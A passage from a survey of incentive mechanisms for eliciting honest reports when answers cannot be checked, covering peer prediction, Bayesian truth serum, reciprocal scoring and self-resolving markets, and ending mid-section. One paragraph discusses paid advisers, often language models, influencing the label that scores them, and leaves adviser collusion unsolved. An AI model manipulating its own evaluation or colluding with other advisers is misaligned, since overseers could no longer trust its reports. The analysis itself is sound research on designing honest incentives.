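A fee can leave users better off when everyone is honest than when everyone always says "good". In an example with eleven users, each pays 0.2 whenever the other ten all give the same answer. A user can't affect her own fee, so it doesn't change her best report. Ten honest users are unanimous only about 7% of the time, so honest users still earn 0.755 on average. When everyone always says "good", each user pays the fee every time, and her earnings fall from 0.887 to 0.687. However, the payer still needs to know users' prior beliefs to set the scores.

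Experiments have given different results on how often people settle on the uninformative equilibria. Kong and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Gao and co-authors paid one group of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk by peer prediction and another a flat fee. The flat-fee workers told the truth more often, even though a flat fee gives no incentive to be honest. But the workers only had to pass on a signal they had been given, which took almost no effort, and the experimenters told them the payoffs without mentioning that honesty was an equilibrium. A payer would normally use peer prediction when honest answers take work, and would explain why honesty pays.

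Shnayder and colleagues cite another 2014 study, by Faltings and co-authors, in which uninformative equilibria did not appear to be a problem. The task had many possible answers, which makes it harder for people to coordinate on one.

A rule that favours agents who side with the majority, such as UMA's in the previous section, is also vulnerable. Chen and Golab (2026), in *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, study whether a payer can fix such a rule by adjusting the majority's reward relative to the minority's penalty. Their agents either report a private signal or ignore it and give the answer that seemed more likely before they saw it.

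In one case, eleven agents receive signals that are wrong 45% of the time, and five of them ignore their signals and all give the same answer. No ratio then makes honest reporting both worth the effort and at least as profitable as joining the five, who need only one of the other six to agree with them. This happens about 98% of the time. In another case, four of ten agents ignore their signals and the error rate is 10%, and a suitable ratio restores the incentive to report honestly. These results apply to this payment rule, and another rule might work in the first case.

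### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, lets the payer do without knowledge of users' prior beliefs. He asks each user for her own answer and for the percentage of people she expects to give each answer. For answer k she receives

log(x_k / y_k),

where x_k is the share of people who gave that answer and y_k is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. The score is positive when an answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. A second payment rewards her predictions. If she predicted q_k for each answer k, she receives the sum of x_k·log(q_k / x_k) over all the answers. This is the logarithmic score again, so her best prediction is her true expectation.

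A user's own experience affects how common she expects each answer to be. In the running example, a user with a good experience expects 66.4% of others to say "good". She also knows that users with bad experiences will predict only 41.1%, so the average prediction will be lower than hers. She therefore expects "good" to be more common than the average prediction. A user with a bad experience reasons the same way about "bad", even when she expects to be in the minority, because an answer's score depends on its share relative to the predictions.

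Suppose a large population answers honestly. If the product is good, 80% say "good" and the geometric mean of the predictions for "good" is 60.3%, so answering "good" scores log(0.8/0.603) = 0.28, while answering "bad" scores −0.63. If the product is bad, answering "good" scores −0.46 and answering "bad" scores 0.34. A user with a good experience believes the product is good with probability 0.727, so she expects a score of 0.08 from answering "good" and −0.37 from answering "bad". A user with a bad experience expects −0.29 from "good" and 0.12 from "bad".

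The payer no longer needs to know the users' prior beliefs, but the users must still all hold the same ones. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, point out that Prelec's proof needs a very large population, so that the observed shares are close to the true ones. The proof also shows only that honesty pays at least as much as any other equilibrium, so another equilibrium could pay just as much. When the two payments have equal weight, all the scores add up to zero whatever people do, so a group that agrees to say "good" and to predict 100% earns as much in total as an honest one. Shnayder and colleagues also doubt that many platforms would adopt a scheme that asks for percentages, because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

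Kong and Schoenebeck propose a scheme for small groups that asks agents for predictions as well as answers. It pays each agent for agreement, but pays the group more when agents with different signals disagree. Agents who collude tend to agree with one another, which lowers the group's total payment. Agents therefore earn more when all are honest than in any other equilibrium where they all use the same strategy, except those where they consistently swap one answer for another.

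### Using many tasks to learn the base rate

People often review more than one product, and their answers about other products show how common each answer is in general. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, a 2013 paper by Dasgupta and Ghosh, uses this to avoid asking for predictions. It is about image labelling and peer grading, where the payer observes neither the truth nor how hard people worked. As Shnayder and colleagues explain the scheme, a user receives 1 if she and a peer agree about a product they both reviewed, and loses 1 if her answer about a second product matches the peer's answer about a third.

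Suppose each product is like the one in the running example. Two honest users agree about the same product with probability 0.63 and about different products with probability 0.505, so each earns the difference, 0.125, on average. If they always say "good", they agree every time in both comparisons and earn nothing. Users who answer at random also earn nothing on average. If an honest review costs $1 of effort, the payer needs to offer $8 for agreement to cover that cost.

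The average payment for an answer is the probability that the peer gives the same answer about this product, minus the probability that the peer gives it about another product. A user therefore says "good" if she thinks the peer is more likely to say "good" about this product than about another. This solves the problem of the maker with a strong reputation, as long as all the products share that reputation. Users have good experiences with 75% of such products. After a bad experience, a user thinks her peer will say "good" with probability 0.66, so she expects to earn 0.66 − 0.75 = −0.09 for "good" and 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 for "bad". She therefore reports honestly, and the payer doesn't need to know the maker's reputation.

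The scheme can fail with more than two answers. Suppose students grade essays as weak, average or strong. Half the essays are poor and receive these grades with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the other half are good and receive them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. "Average" and "strong" then each make up 30% of all grades. A student who finds an essay average thinks a peer will call it average with probability 0.333 and strong with probability 0.367. Her expected payment is 0.033 for reporting "average" and 0.067 for reporting "strong", so she inflates the grade. Shnayder and colleagues show that students have no incentive to misreport if seeing one signal always makes a peer less likely to see any other. They found that grades on a large online-course platform do not meet this condition.

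Their Correlated Agreement mechanism counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Here "average" and "strong" count as agreement, so the student earns 0.1 whichever of the two she reports and no longer gains by inflating the grade. In general, no combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and answering without looking pays strictly less. Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness. It requires the payer to know which pairs of answers are positively correlated. He can estimate this from the reports if there are many tasks, but the guarantee then becomes approximate.

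Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, devised a payment that doesn't require the payer to know the correlations. For yes-or-no questions, the payer splits at least four tasks into two groups of two or more. In each group, the payer multiplies the number of tasks on which both users said "good" by the number on which both said "bad", then subtracts the product of the two counts of disagreement, one for each direction. The result is the determinant of the two-by-two table of counts, and the user's payment is the product of the two groups' determinants.

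Suppose two users review the same ten products, split into two groups of five. In the first group, they both say "good" twice and "bad" twice, and disagree once, so the determinant of the table counting their pairs of answers is 2 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 4. In the second, they both say "good" three times and "bad" once, and disagree once, so the determinant is 3 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 3. Each user receives 4 × 3 = 12. If one of them had always said "good", both determinants would have been zero.

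The average determinant is proportional to the determinant of the underlying probabilities, which in the running example is 0.365 × 0.265 − 0.185² = 0.0625. If a user answers a fifth of the tasks by coin toss and the rest honestly, she multiplies this number by 0.8. Her expected payment is proportional to its square, so she earns only 64% of what she would by answering every task honestly. Kong uses the fact that no reporting strategy can multiply the determinant by a factor with absolute value above 1, and that only honest reporting and always swapping the two labels reach 1.

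The peer's strategy enters as a separate factor, so honesty is best whatever the peer does, a property Kong calls dominant truthfulness. However, every strategy pays zero if the peer answers without looking at the task. Because of the squaring, the payer doesn't need to know whether two people have similar or opposite tastes. In one of Kong's examples, two users mostly disagree, so the determinants are −6 and −4, but the payment is their product, 24, which is still positive.

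The payments vary widely. With two groups of five tasks, honest users in the running example receive about 1.56 on average, but a single payment can be anywhere between −36 and 36. An expected-value maximiser wouldn't mind this variation, but many people would. The proof also assumes that users do not communicate and that each user applies the same strategy to every task, which is plausible if the tasks look alike and arrive in random order. Kong (2021), in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks*, found a larger family of such payments and showed that the determinant version may not be the best at rewarding effort.

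Liu and Chen, whose correction for noisy records appeared in the previous section, use many tasks to estimate error rates. Suppose the payer knows that half the products are good, and sees that peers say "good" 55% of the time and that two peers both say "good" for 36.5% of products. If their errors are independent, only two pairs of error rates fit. Either peers miss 20% of good products and praise 30% of bad ones, or they miss 70% of good products and praise 80% of bad ones. If the payer assumes that peers are usually right, he can choose the first pair, treat a peer's answer as the noisy record, and apply the correction. He can then elicit a user's probability that the product is good, which users don't report in any of the other schemes here.

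The schemes differ in what they require and in how much they secure:

| Scheme | What the payer needs | What honesty secures |
|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | Users' prior beliefs and the chance of each signal | A user who lies alone loses, but other equilibria may pay more |
| Bayesian truth serum | A very large group and each person's predictions | No other equilibrium pays more, but some may pay the same |
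| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Two people, at least three similar tasks, and positively correlated yes-or-no signals | Pays more than anything except exchanging the labels |
| Correlated Agreement | Two people, at least three similar tasks, and the pairs of answers that are positively correlated | Nothing pays more, and answering without looking pays less |
| Kong's determinant | Two people and twice as many similar tasks as there are possible answers | The best strategy whatever others do, though exchanging the labels ties |

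### Exchanged labels and the limits of what a payer can elicit

If all users say "bad" for good experiences and "good" for bad ones, their answers reveal as much as honest ones to anyone who knows about the swap. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a payer who doesn't know users' prior beliefs can never rule this out by payment alone. For any scheme and any consistent swap of labels, the swap pays at least as much as honesty in some setting. This is because the swapped answers look exactly like honest answers from a different population, one in which the two labels are reversed. Payments that favour honesty in one population would therefore favour the swap in the other.

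Knowing the prior beliefs helps, but possibly not by much. In the running example of peer prediction, honest users average 0.768, while users who all swap the labels are also in equilibrium and average 0.763. Kong and Schoenebeck regard such equilibria as unnatural and risky because they require extreme coordination. That seems right for words like "good" and "bad", since people can easily coordinate on honesty by using the ordinary meanings. The result mainly limits what can be proved about the payments, and surveys are unlikely to go wrong this way.

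*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) works out when a payer can make honesty a strict equilibrium. Its condition for a single task builds on a 2017 result by Frongillo and Witkowski. With yes-or-no answers, a user's belief about her peer is a number between 0 and 1, and the payer needs a cut-off that separates the beliefs of all users who had a good experience from those of all users who had a bad one. No cut-off can do this if the payer doesn't know whether the maker has a strong reputation, because a belief of about 0.66 can follow either a good experience with an ordinary maker or a bad experience with a respected one.

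With several tasks, the cut-off may depend on how often peers give each answer. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme it equals the base rate, 0.55 for the ordinary maker and 0.75 for the respected one, which puts the beliefs on the correct sides. Zheng and colleagues prove that if the payer scores each answer separately, some set of boundaries must separate the beliefs for every possible base rate. With two tasks, the numbers that define those boundaries must be linear functions of the base rate. With more tasks, they can also involve products of the answer frequencies.

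Kong's determinant payment does not score answers separately, so this condition doesn't cover it, but a broader condition from Zheng and colleagues does. If the labels on one person's answers were erased from the full joint distribution of everyone's answers, the payer must know enough about the setting to restore them. In Kong's scheme, the payer assumes nothing about how users' signals are related, so he can't restore the labels, and the scheme therefore can't make honesty strictly better than an exchange. The payer in Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme can restore them because he assumes that the signals are positively correlated.

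Zheng and colleagues also find that other people's answers are a poorer substitute for an outcome when the payer wants only a summary of someone's belief. In the previous section, one patient's result was enough to elicit a drug company's mean estimate without its whole distribution. Suppose the payer instead has two participants whose signals are independent given the truth, scores each answer separately, and is uncertain about how the signals arise. In some such cases, the payer can elicit an average of this kind only if it is equivalent to the participant's entire belief about the state of the world.

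### Irrelevant cues and direct checks

All these guarantees assume that the only information two people have in common is the information the payer wants. Students who grade essays can also see how long the essays are. Suppose half the essays are long, length has nothing to do with quality, and every student marks only the long ones "good". Two students then always agree when they grade the same essay, but only half the time when they grade different essays. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment each earns 0.5, four times what honest grading earned in the running example. Under Kong's determinant payment they earn sixteen times as much as honest graders. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume that each agent knows nothing about a task except one signal. But students could easily settle on such a cue without discussing it.

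Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, propose a simpler scheme for cases where a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, can grade a few essays. With some probability, the payer rewards a student only if she agrees with the assistant's grade. Otherwise, he rewards her unconditionally. They prove that this scheme gives stronger incentives with less checking than a large set of peer-prediction schemes that also use such checks.

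Peer payments can increase the amount of checking needed. Suppose careful grading costs a student $1 of effort and agrees with the assistant 80% of the time, while grading by length agrees 50% of the time. If the reward is $20, checking one answer in six gives a careful student an extra 0.3 × $20 × 1/6 = $1, which just covers her effort. Now add Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment at $8 for agreement. Students who all grade by length earn $4 from it, while careful students earn $1. To make careful grading equally worthwhile, the checks must now cover this $3 difference plus the $1 of effort, so the assistant has to check two answers in three.

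Rewarding students for agreeing with an assistant has the same weakness as rewarding them for agreeing with a peer. If almost every essay is good, a student who finds one bad may still expect the assistant to call it good. Miller and colleagues mention that a payer who can verify something independently can solve this by paying people for how well they predict his information. This is an ordinary scoring rule with the assistant's grade as the outcome.

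When agents already know the answer and only want a high grade, the payer can use their reports to decide whom to check. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) considers a home exam in which students report their own scores, between 0 and 1, and the teacher can retest some of them. The teacher picks a floor, say 0.5. Anyone who reports 0.5 or less gets 0.5 without a retest. A student who reports a higher score t faces a retest with probability (t − 0.5)/t, and gets zero if the retest shows a different score.

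A student who falsely claims 0.8 escapes the retest with probability 0.625, so she expects a grade of 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Any other false claim above the floor gives her the same expected grade, and she can get 0.5 by telling the truth, so she gains nothing by lying. However, weak students get more than they earned. A lower floor reduces that error but requires more retests, and Meir and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind offers a better trade-off when a retest reveals the true score. If the retest is noisy, even an honest student's result can differ from her report, and Meir and colleagues use proper scoring rules to set the grades.

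Direct checks, such as having a teaching assistant regrade an essay, need somebody who can find out the answer at an acceptable cost. Kong points out that they are impossible when the question is subjective. For example, nobody can check whether a diner enjoyed her meal.

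## Questions that resolve too late, or only if the forecaster is there to be paid

Some questions have answers that anyone will be able to check, but only after decades. For example, the number of people pandemics kill this century will not be on record until about 2101. A long wait reduces the reward for careful work, but it distorts the forecaster's report only if the forecaster is more likely to be paid, or is paid sooner, after one outcome than after the other.

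### Delay that is the same for every outcome

Suppose a forecaster will receive her score in thirty years and discounts future money at 5% a year, so a dollar paid then is worth about 23 cents to her now. Discounting shrinks both possible payments by the same proportion, so her best report doesn't change.

Discounting delayed payments reduces the forecaster's reward for research. Under the quadratic score, research raises her expected score by the average squared change in her belief. If she starts at 0.5, and a week's reading would move her to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chance, the reading adds 0.04 to her expected score. When a perfect forecast earns $100, that is worth $4 to her if the payer settles immediately and 93 cents if he settles in thirty years. He can restore the incentive by multiplying every payment by 4.3, provided she trusts him to be around to pay it.

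Delay is a bigger problem for markets, because traders must put up money at the start. Suppose a trader thinks an event has probability 0.9, and a share that pays a dollar in thirty years if it happens sells for 60 cents. Her expected payment is worth only 21 cents today, so she doesn't buy, and the price never reflects what she knows. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) discusses this problem and a second one, that traders lose interest long before the market closes. The organiser can invest the stakes to earn a return, or use play money, which doesn't seem to reduce accuracy in markets on politics and sport. Neither remedy keeps traders interested for thirty years. Graefe and Weinhardt proposed settling the market on the prices of a separate market among experts, which shortens the wait. But as Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams point out, an organiser who already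 knows who the experts are has less need for a market.

### Payment that depends on the outcome

Suppose the question is whether a major war will break out. War may bankrupt the payer or kill the forecaster, so she thinks she is half as likely to be paid if it happens as if it doesn't. If she believes the probability of war is 0.10, the weighted-outcome formula gives a best report of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90) = 0.053. Scaling up every payment doesn't change this. Doubling only the payments that follow a war makes the weights equal again, but to choose that multiple the payer has to know how much less likely the forecaster thinks she is to be paid after a war.

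Unequal waiting can also push a report above the forecaster's belief. A question such as "will this happen within thirty years?" resolves Yes as soon as the event occurs, but No only at the deadline. Suppose a Yes would come after fifteen years. A forecaster with a 5% annual discount rate then gives the payment for Yes a weight of 0.48 and the payment for No a weight of 0.23, so she reports 0.19 when she believes the probability is 0.10. The payer can avoid this by settling at the deadline whatever the outcome.

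After human extinction, nobody would be left to make or receive a payment, so that outcome has zero weight in a forecaster's expected payment. Any forecaster who isn't certain of extinction therefore maximises expected payment by reporting a probability of zero, and no multiplier on the payment can correct this.

A forecaster gains little money by reporting zero instead of what she believes. If a perfect forecast earns $100, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% earns $89.10 on average by reporting it and $90 by reporting zero. Many people would give up 90 cents to say what they think. The more serious problem is that the payment gives her no reason to find out whether the risk is 1% or 10%, since reporting zero pays the most either way.

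### Paying in advance

The payer can instead give the forecaster S(r, 1) today, the amount she would earn if the event occurred, and pay the difference S(r, 0) − S(r, 1) if the deadline passes without it. Under the quadratic score this difference is 1 − 2r. With $100 for a perfect forecast, a report of 0.1 earns $19 now and another $80 if humanity is still here in thirty years. A report of zero earns nothing now and $100 later. Leaving interest aside, she ends up with S(r, 1) after extinction and S(r, 0) otherwise, so honest reporting is optimal again. A bet between a pessimist and a sceptic works the same way, with the sceptic paying now and the pessimist repaying more later if the world has survived.

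The interest rate on the delayed payment affects her report. Let s be what a promised dollar is worth to her today, allowing for the chance that extinction prevents its payment. Her best report is then 1 − s. If the payer adds interest at her discount rate, s equals the probability she gives to survival, and her report is honest. But if he adds 5% a year and she discounts at 5.4%, a promised dollar is worth only 89 cents today even if she considers extinction impossible, and she then reports a risk of 0.11. When the risk is 1%, an error of less than 0.04 of a percentage point in the interest rate shifts her report by as much as the risk itself.

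Anything else that makes later money less attractive has the same effect. A 10% chance that the payer defaults is indistinguishable from a 10% chance of extinction, and so is a 10% chance that the forecaster dies of an unrelated cause, if she doesn't care about her heirs. In the bet, the sceptic also has to trust the pessimist to repay the money decades later, when the pessimist may have had good reason to spend it. Advance payment is therefore more useful for large risks over a few years than for small risks over a century.

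### Reciprocal scoring

If the outcome comes too late, the payer can base payment on something observable sooner. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose paying skilled forecasters for predicting the forecasts of other skilled forecasters. The organiser recruits people with strong track records, divides them into two teams that don't communicate, and pays each person according to the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median. This lets the organiser pay everyone within days, whatever the question.

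Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers is a form of peer prediction, and it has the usual problem of bad equilibria. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling, and each of these is an equilibrium. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, only the third remains an equilibrium.

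That argument depends on requiring all the answers to match. It doesn't obviously carry over to the version the organiser would use, because one conscientious person on a team of twelve can't determine the team's median. In that version, the case for honesty depends on a belief that most of the other team will work hard.

Karger and colleagues also formally model forecasters who care about both the truth and the prize for being close to the average forecast. Each forecaster does research that produces an unbiased estimate, and none has any prior view of the answer. A forecaster's own estimate is then her best guess of both the truth and the average forecast, so she reports it.

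The absence of a prior view matters. Suppose instead that everyone starts from a familiar figure of 100 million deaths, and that each person's research deserves the same weight as this figure. A forecaster whose research points to 500 million should believe 300 million. But she expects the average forecast to be lower than that, because the others will also pull their estimates back towards 100 million. If she and everyone else give equal weight to the truth and the prize, she reports 233 million. If they care only about the prize, each pulls back further because the others do, until they all report 100 million and their forecasts no longer reflect their research. In the original model a larger prize leads to more effort, but here it also moves the forecasts towards what everybody already knew. Waggoner and Chen proved in 2014 that paying people for how close their answers are to one another's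 elicits only their common knowledge.

The proposed remedy is to make knowledge common by having team members share what they find. A forecaster who finds a useful article in an obscure language would ignore it if she thought the other team hadn't seen it. But if each of fifty people on that team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for information that many people could find, but not for an insight that only one person is likely to have.

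### Two studies of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in June 2021 with ten questions about COVID-19, the weather, share prices and oil, all of which would resolve on June 30. After exclusions, the sample was 1,284 people recruited online, who gave five percentiles for each quantity, from the 5th to the 95th. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. Five people in each group would win $100. A separate group of 17 "superforecasters", identified as unusually accurate in an earlier government-funded tournament, answered the same questions. In the table, errors are in standard deviations of the control group's errors, and lower is better.

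| Group | People | What decided the bonus | Median error of the 50th percentile | Median error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | A random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | The actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | The superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | The actual outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

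On the main measure, the 50th percentile, reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring and clearly better than no incentive. Median time on the survey was also similar in the two paid groups, at 44 and 41 minutes, against 37 in the control group. However, the standard errors were about 0.05 in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 0.1 between the two scoring methods. A difference that large would be more than half their advantage over the control group.

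Ordinary scoring did better on the second measure, and chance alone would produce so large a gap only about 3% of the time. But this measure is a poor test of honesty because it adds up the squared distances of all five percentiles from the outcome. A forecaster would therefore do best by giving her expected value for all five, and an honest wide range counts as error.

The result is good evidence that people work hard at predicting an expert panel and that their answers then track the truth. It is weaker evidence about questions that never resolve. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on the actual outcomes, so the reciprocal group was predicting people who had a reason to be accurate. On an unresolvable question, each team can only be scored against the other. The ten questions were also about familiar quantities with plenty of recent data, so forecasters could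 reasonably expect competent strangers to reach similar answers.

In the second study, each team did try to predict the other's estimates. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters spent two weeks estimating American deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The difference between the two estimates was the policy's expected effect. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They thought that a bundle of a mask mandate, mask distribution and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives in 2020, over 40,000, and that a $20 billion vaccine prize would save the fewest.

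The scheme pays for agreement, so a high correlation is only weak evidence of accuracy. The forecasts of total deaths can be checked, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the count had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. These errors don't show that the policy ranking was wrong, and Karger and colleagues found that later research agreed with parts of it, such as the small effect of banning only large gatherings. Other studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked first among single policies, although the hypothetical order they considered was stricter than most real ones in the United States.

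In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the same people would have made better forecasts for a flat fee.

### Reciprocal scoring for existential risk

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed using the method in tournaments on threats to human survival. For every question that will take years to resolve, the organiser would also ask each team to predict the other team's median forecast, which they call "shadowing". Forecasters would learn within days how well they had predicted the other team's 25-year forecast of engineered pandemics, for example, and would receive their prizes without waiting for an outcome they might not survive.

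This removes the zero weight on extinction, since forecasters no longer have to wait for the event to be paid. But it pays them only for predicting the other team's forecast. A forecaster who thinks the risk is 10% and expects the other team to say 1% should predict 1%. Shadowing lets her state her own 10% separately, which keeps the disagreement visible, but she isn't paid for getting that number right.

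Shared errors are harder to deal with. If both teams underestimate a risk for the same reason, each predicts the other's forecasts well and both win their prizes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe scores based on such predictions as a silver standard, to be trusted only where they reduce noise or bias or help to predict things that can be checked. For existential risk, those things would be short-run indicators, such as early signs of a trend. A team that predicts these indicators well has shown some skill, but its record on events a year ahead is limited evidence that its probability for an event over a century is accurate.

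### Markets that settle on their own prices

A market can also use its own prices to resolve a question. In the simplest design, the organiser closes trading at a time unknown to the traders and settles every contract at the final price. Traders would then seem to have to anticipate what average opinion expects average opinion to be, as in the beauty contest to which John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market.

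Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams think that traders will usually still bet on the question itself. To predict one another, traders need something they all have in mind, and only the question is sure to be that, so a convention of taking it at face value should arise. They point to shares, which trade on companies' earnings although no final event ever reveals their correct price. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat stronger than it is, because a share also entitles its owner to dividends, which don't depend on what other traders think.

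They tested the idea by running pairs of markets that differed only in how they resolved. Trading was very similar in both, but there were only six participants, four students and two professionals, and they describe the study as too small for statistical inference. In a later comparison under the same title, Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) found that the price paths of matched markets were significantly more alike than those of randomly paired ones, and that average accuracy was practically equivalent. So the convention can arise, but it might not survive a trader who profits from a false price.

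### The last trader as a substitute for the outcome

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a market in which honesty doesn't depend on such a convention.

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each has a private signal, sees all the earlier reports, and reports a probability once.
2. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
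3. The last report becomes the reference, which takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last k traders receive a flat fee. The organiser pays everyone else according to how much she moved the forecast towards the reference.

If a trader changes the forecast from q₀ to q and the reference is R, she receives

R·log(q/q₀) + (1 − R)·log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Srinivasan and colleagues call this a cross-entropy payment. It is the payment from the logarithmic market scoring rule, averaged over the outcomes of an event with probability R. A trader who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 0.10 if the last report is 0.8 and loses 0.10 if it is 0.3. If she couldn't influence the last report, she would do best by reporting what she expects it to be.

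An honest trader should expect the last report to equal her own belief on average. Later traders will learn more, but if she could predict which way the new evidence would move them, she would already have changed her own belief in that direction. This holds only if she tells the truth, because later traders learn from her report, so by lying she can change the last report, which serves as the reference.

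Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which a trader earns more by lying. The market starts at 0.5. The first trader's signal can lead her to believe either 0.49 or 0.99, and she sees the one that implies 0.49. The next trader, who has almost no information of his own, will be the last, and her report is scored against his. If she reports 0.49, he reports about the same and she earns roughly nothing. If she claims 0.99, he believes her and reports about 0.99, and she earns 0.64. When the last trader copies her, her payment depends only on how confident their shared forecast is, and she earns more when it is more confident.

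More information in the reference removes this advantage. Suppose several traders follow her before the market ends, each with an independent signal that is right 70% of the time. With five traders, she expects her lie to produce a last report of 0.94 on average, and it still earns her 0.39. With ten, the additional evidence reduces the effect of her lie, and the expected last report falls to 0.82. That is too far from 0.99, so she loses 0.16 by lying, while honesty still earns about zero.

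The organiser pays the last k traders a flat fee because too little new evidence arrives after their reports to score them. Random stopping keeps those traders honest, because no trader knows when she reports whether she will be among the last k. If the organiser wants to score about 20 traders and needs k = 10, he ends the market with probability 1/30 after each report. Each trader then has a 71% chance that her report will be scored.

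Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a strict equilibrium when k is large enough. The necessary k grows with the logarithm of the precision required, and grows faster as later traders' signals become less informative. Their formula covers the worst case and can give a much larger k than necessary. In the example above, it gives more than 200 later traders, although ten are enough.

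The proof makes several assumptions:

- All traders are risk-neutral and perfectly rational, and everyone knows this.
- They share the same prior beliefs about the event and about how signals arise.
- Different signals always lead to different beliefs, so a trader can work out from a report what its author saw.
- Signals are independent of one another once the truth is given.
- No signal is arbitrarily weak or arbitrarily strong.

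Many theories of ordinary prediction markets also need most of these assumptions, and only the last is new. But the fourth matters more here than in a market with an outcome. If two hundred traders have all read the same mistaken article, their signals are not independent, and the last trader will report the same mistake with great confidence. In an ordinary market they would eventually lose money for this, but here they are paid for agreeing.

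Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If every trader repeats the opening forecast, nobody can gain by doing anything else, but all the scored payments are zero, so this equilibrium is less tempting than its counterparts in simple peer prediction. It also matters that the organiser uses a single final reference, because if each trader were instead scored against someone an even number of places later, traders could alternate between reports of 0 and 1 and each earn an infinite amount.

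### Manipulation when no outcome corrects the price

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), a blogger revisits a 2008 criticism of the book *Predictocracy*, which proposed markets that resolve without reference to the truth. The danger is that someone with an outside interest in a false price can impose one, and nobody will profit by correcting it.

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.3 and a manipulator pushes the price to 0.8. In an ordinary market with logarithmic scoring, a trader who pushes it back can expect to earn 0.58, because the event will decide her payment. If the market instead pays out according to its own final price, she earns 0.58 if the price stays at 0.3 but loses 0.53 if the manipulator returns and the market closes at 0.8. She therefore corrects the price only if she thinks it has at least about an even chance of staying corrected. A manipulator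 known for persistence may not have to spend much, because traders who expect him to return will leave the price alone.

Random stopping gives some protection, because a manipulator doesn't know which report will be the last. An earlier false report is only one signal among many, and its influence shrinks as honest traders add theirs. But if three of thirty traders are manipulators and the traders arrive in random order, there is about a 10% chance that a manipulator makes the final report, in which case every scored trader is paid according to a false reference. A manipulator who can open many accounts can raise that chance. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final reports to reduce the effect of uninformed traders, which would also reduce the influence of a single manipulator. Their theorem doesn't cover such manipulators, because it assumes that traders care only about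 what the market pays them.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) considers paid advice, often from language models. The payer combines reports into a decision and later judges each adviser against a label, such as an audit or a peer's report. Advice should affect the decision, but no adviser should be able to affect the label that determines her own payment. The paper measures how much influence advisers can have over the label before the incentive stops working.

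Suppose that honesty pays the adviser $10 more than the best lie when she has no influence on the label, and that the label can change her payment by at most $40. If her report can shift the label's probabilities by at most 0.05, the advantage of honesty falls by no more than 2 × $40 × 0.05 = $4. Honesty then remains best as long as her outside interest in the decision is worth less than $6. Doubling every payment raises that limit to $12, so larger payments can offset a larger outside interest. They can't offset too much influence over the label, however. If her report can shift the probabilities by 0.15, the possible loss is $12, which exceeds the $10 advantage, and larger payments increase both amounts in proportion.

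In the market of Srinivasan and colleagues, a trader still has some influence on the reference she is scored against, because the last trader reads the earlier reports. They rely on later evidence to keep this influence small. They also consider running two separate markets and scoring each against the other, so that no trader can affect her own reference. Each market then has only half the traders, and unless the other market is well informed, a trader has a reason to shade her report towards the common prior, as in reciprocal scoring. Della Penna favours labels that leave out the adviser's own report, and proves that in one standard model with redundant information, the incentive for honesty stays constant under such a label but shrinks exponentially as the redundancy grows if payments are settled on the shared record. Two advisers can still agree to support each other, and Della Penna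 treats collusion as a separate problem that this design doesn't solve.

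## Forecasts that change the outcome or decide which outcome is seen

Even if a payer records outcomes accurately and promptly, forecasters may still have a reason to lie, because their forecasts can affect what happens or which outcome the payer sees. The payer may choose an action based on a forecast and then see only that action's result. People may also react to the forecast and so change the probability of the event.

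### When the payer sees only the action he chose

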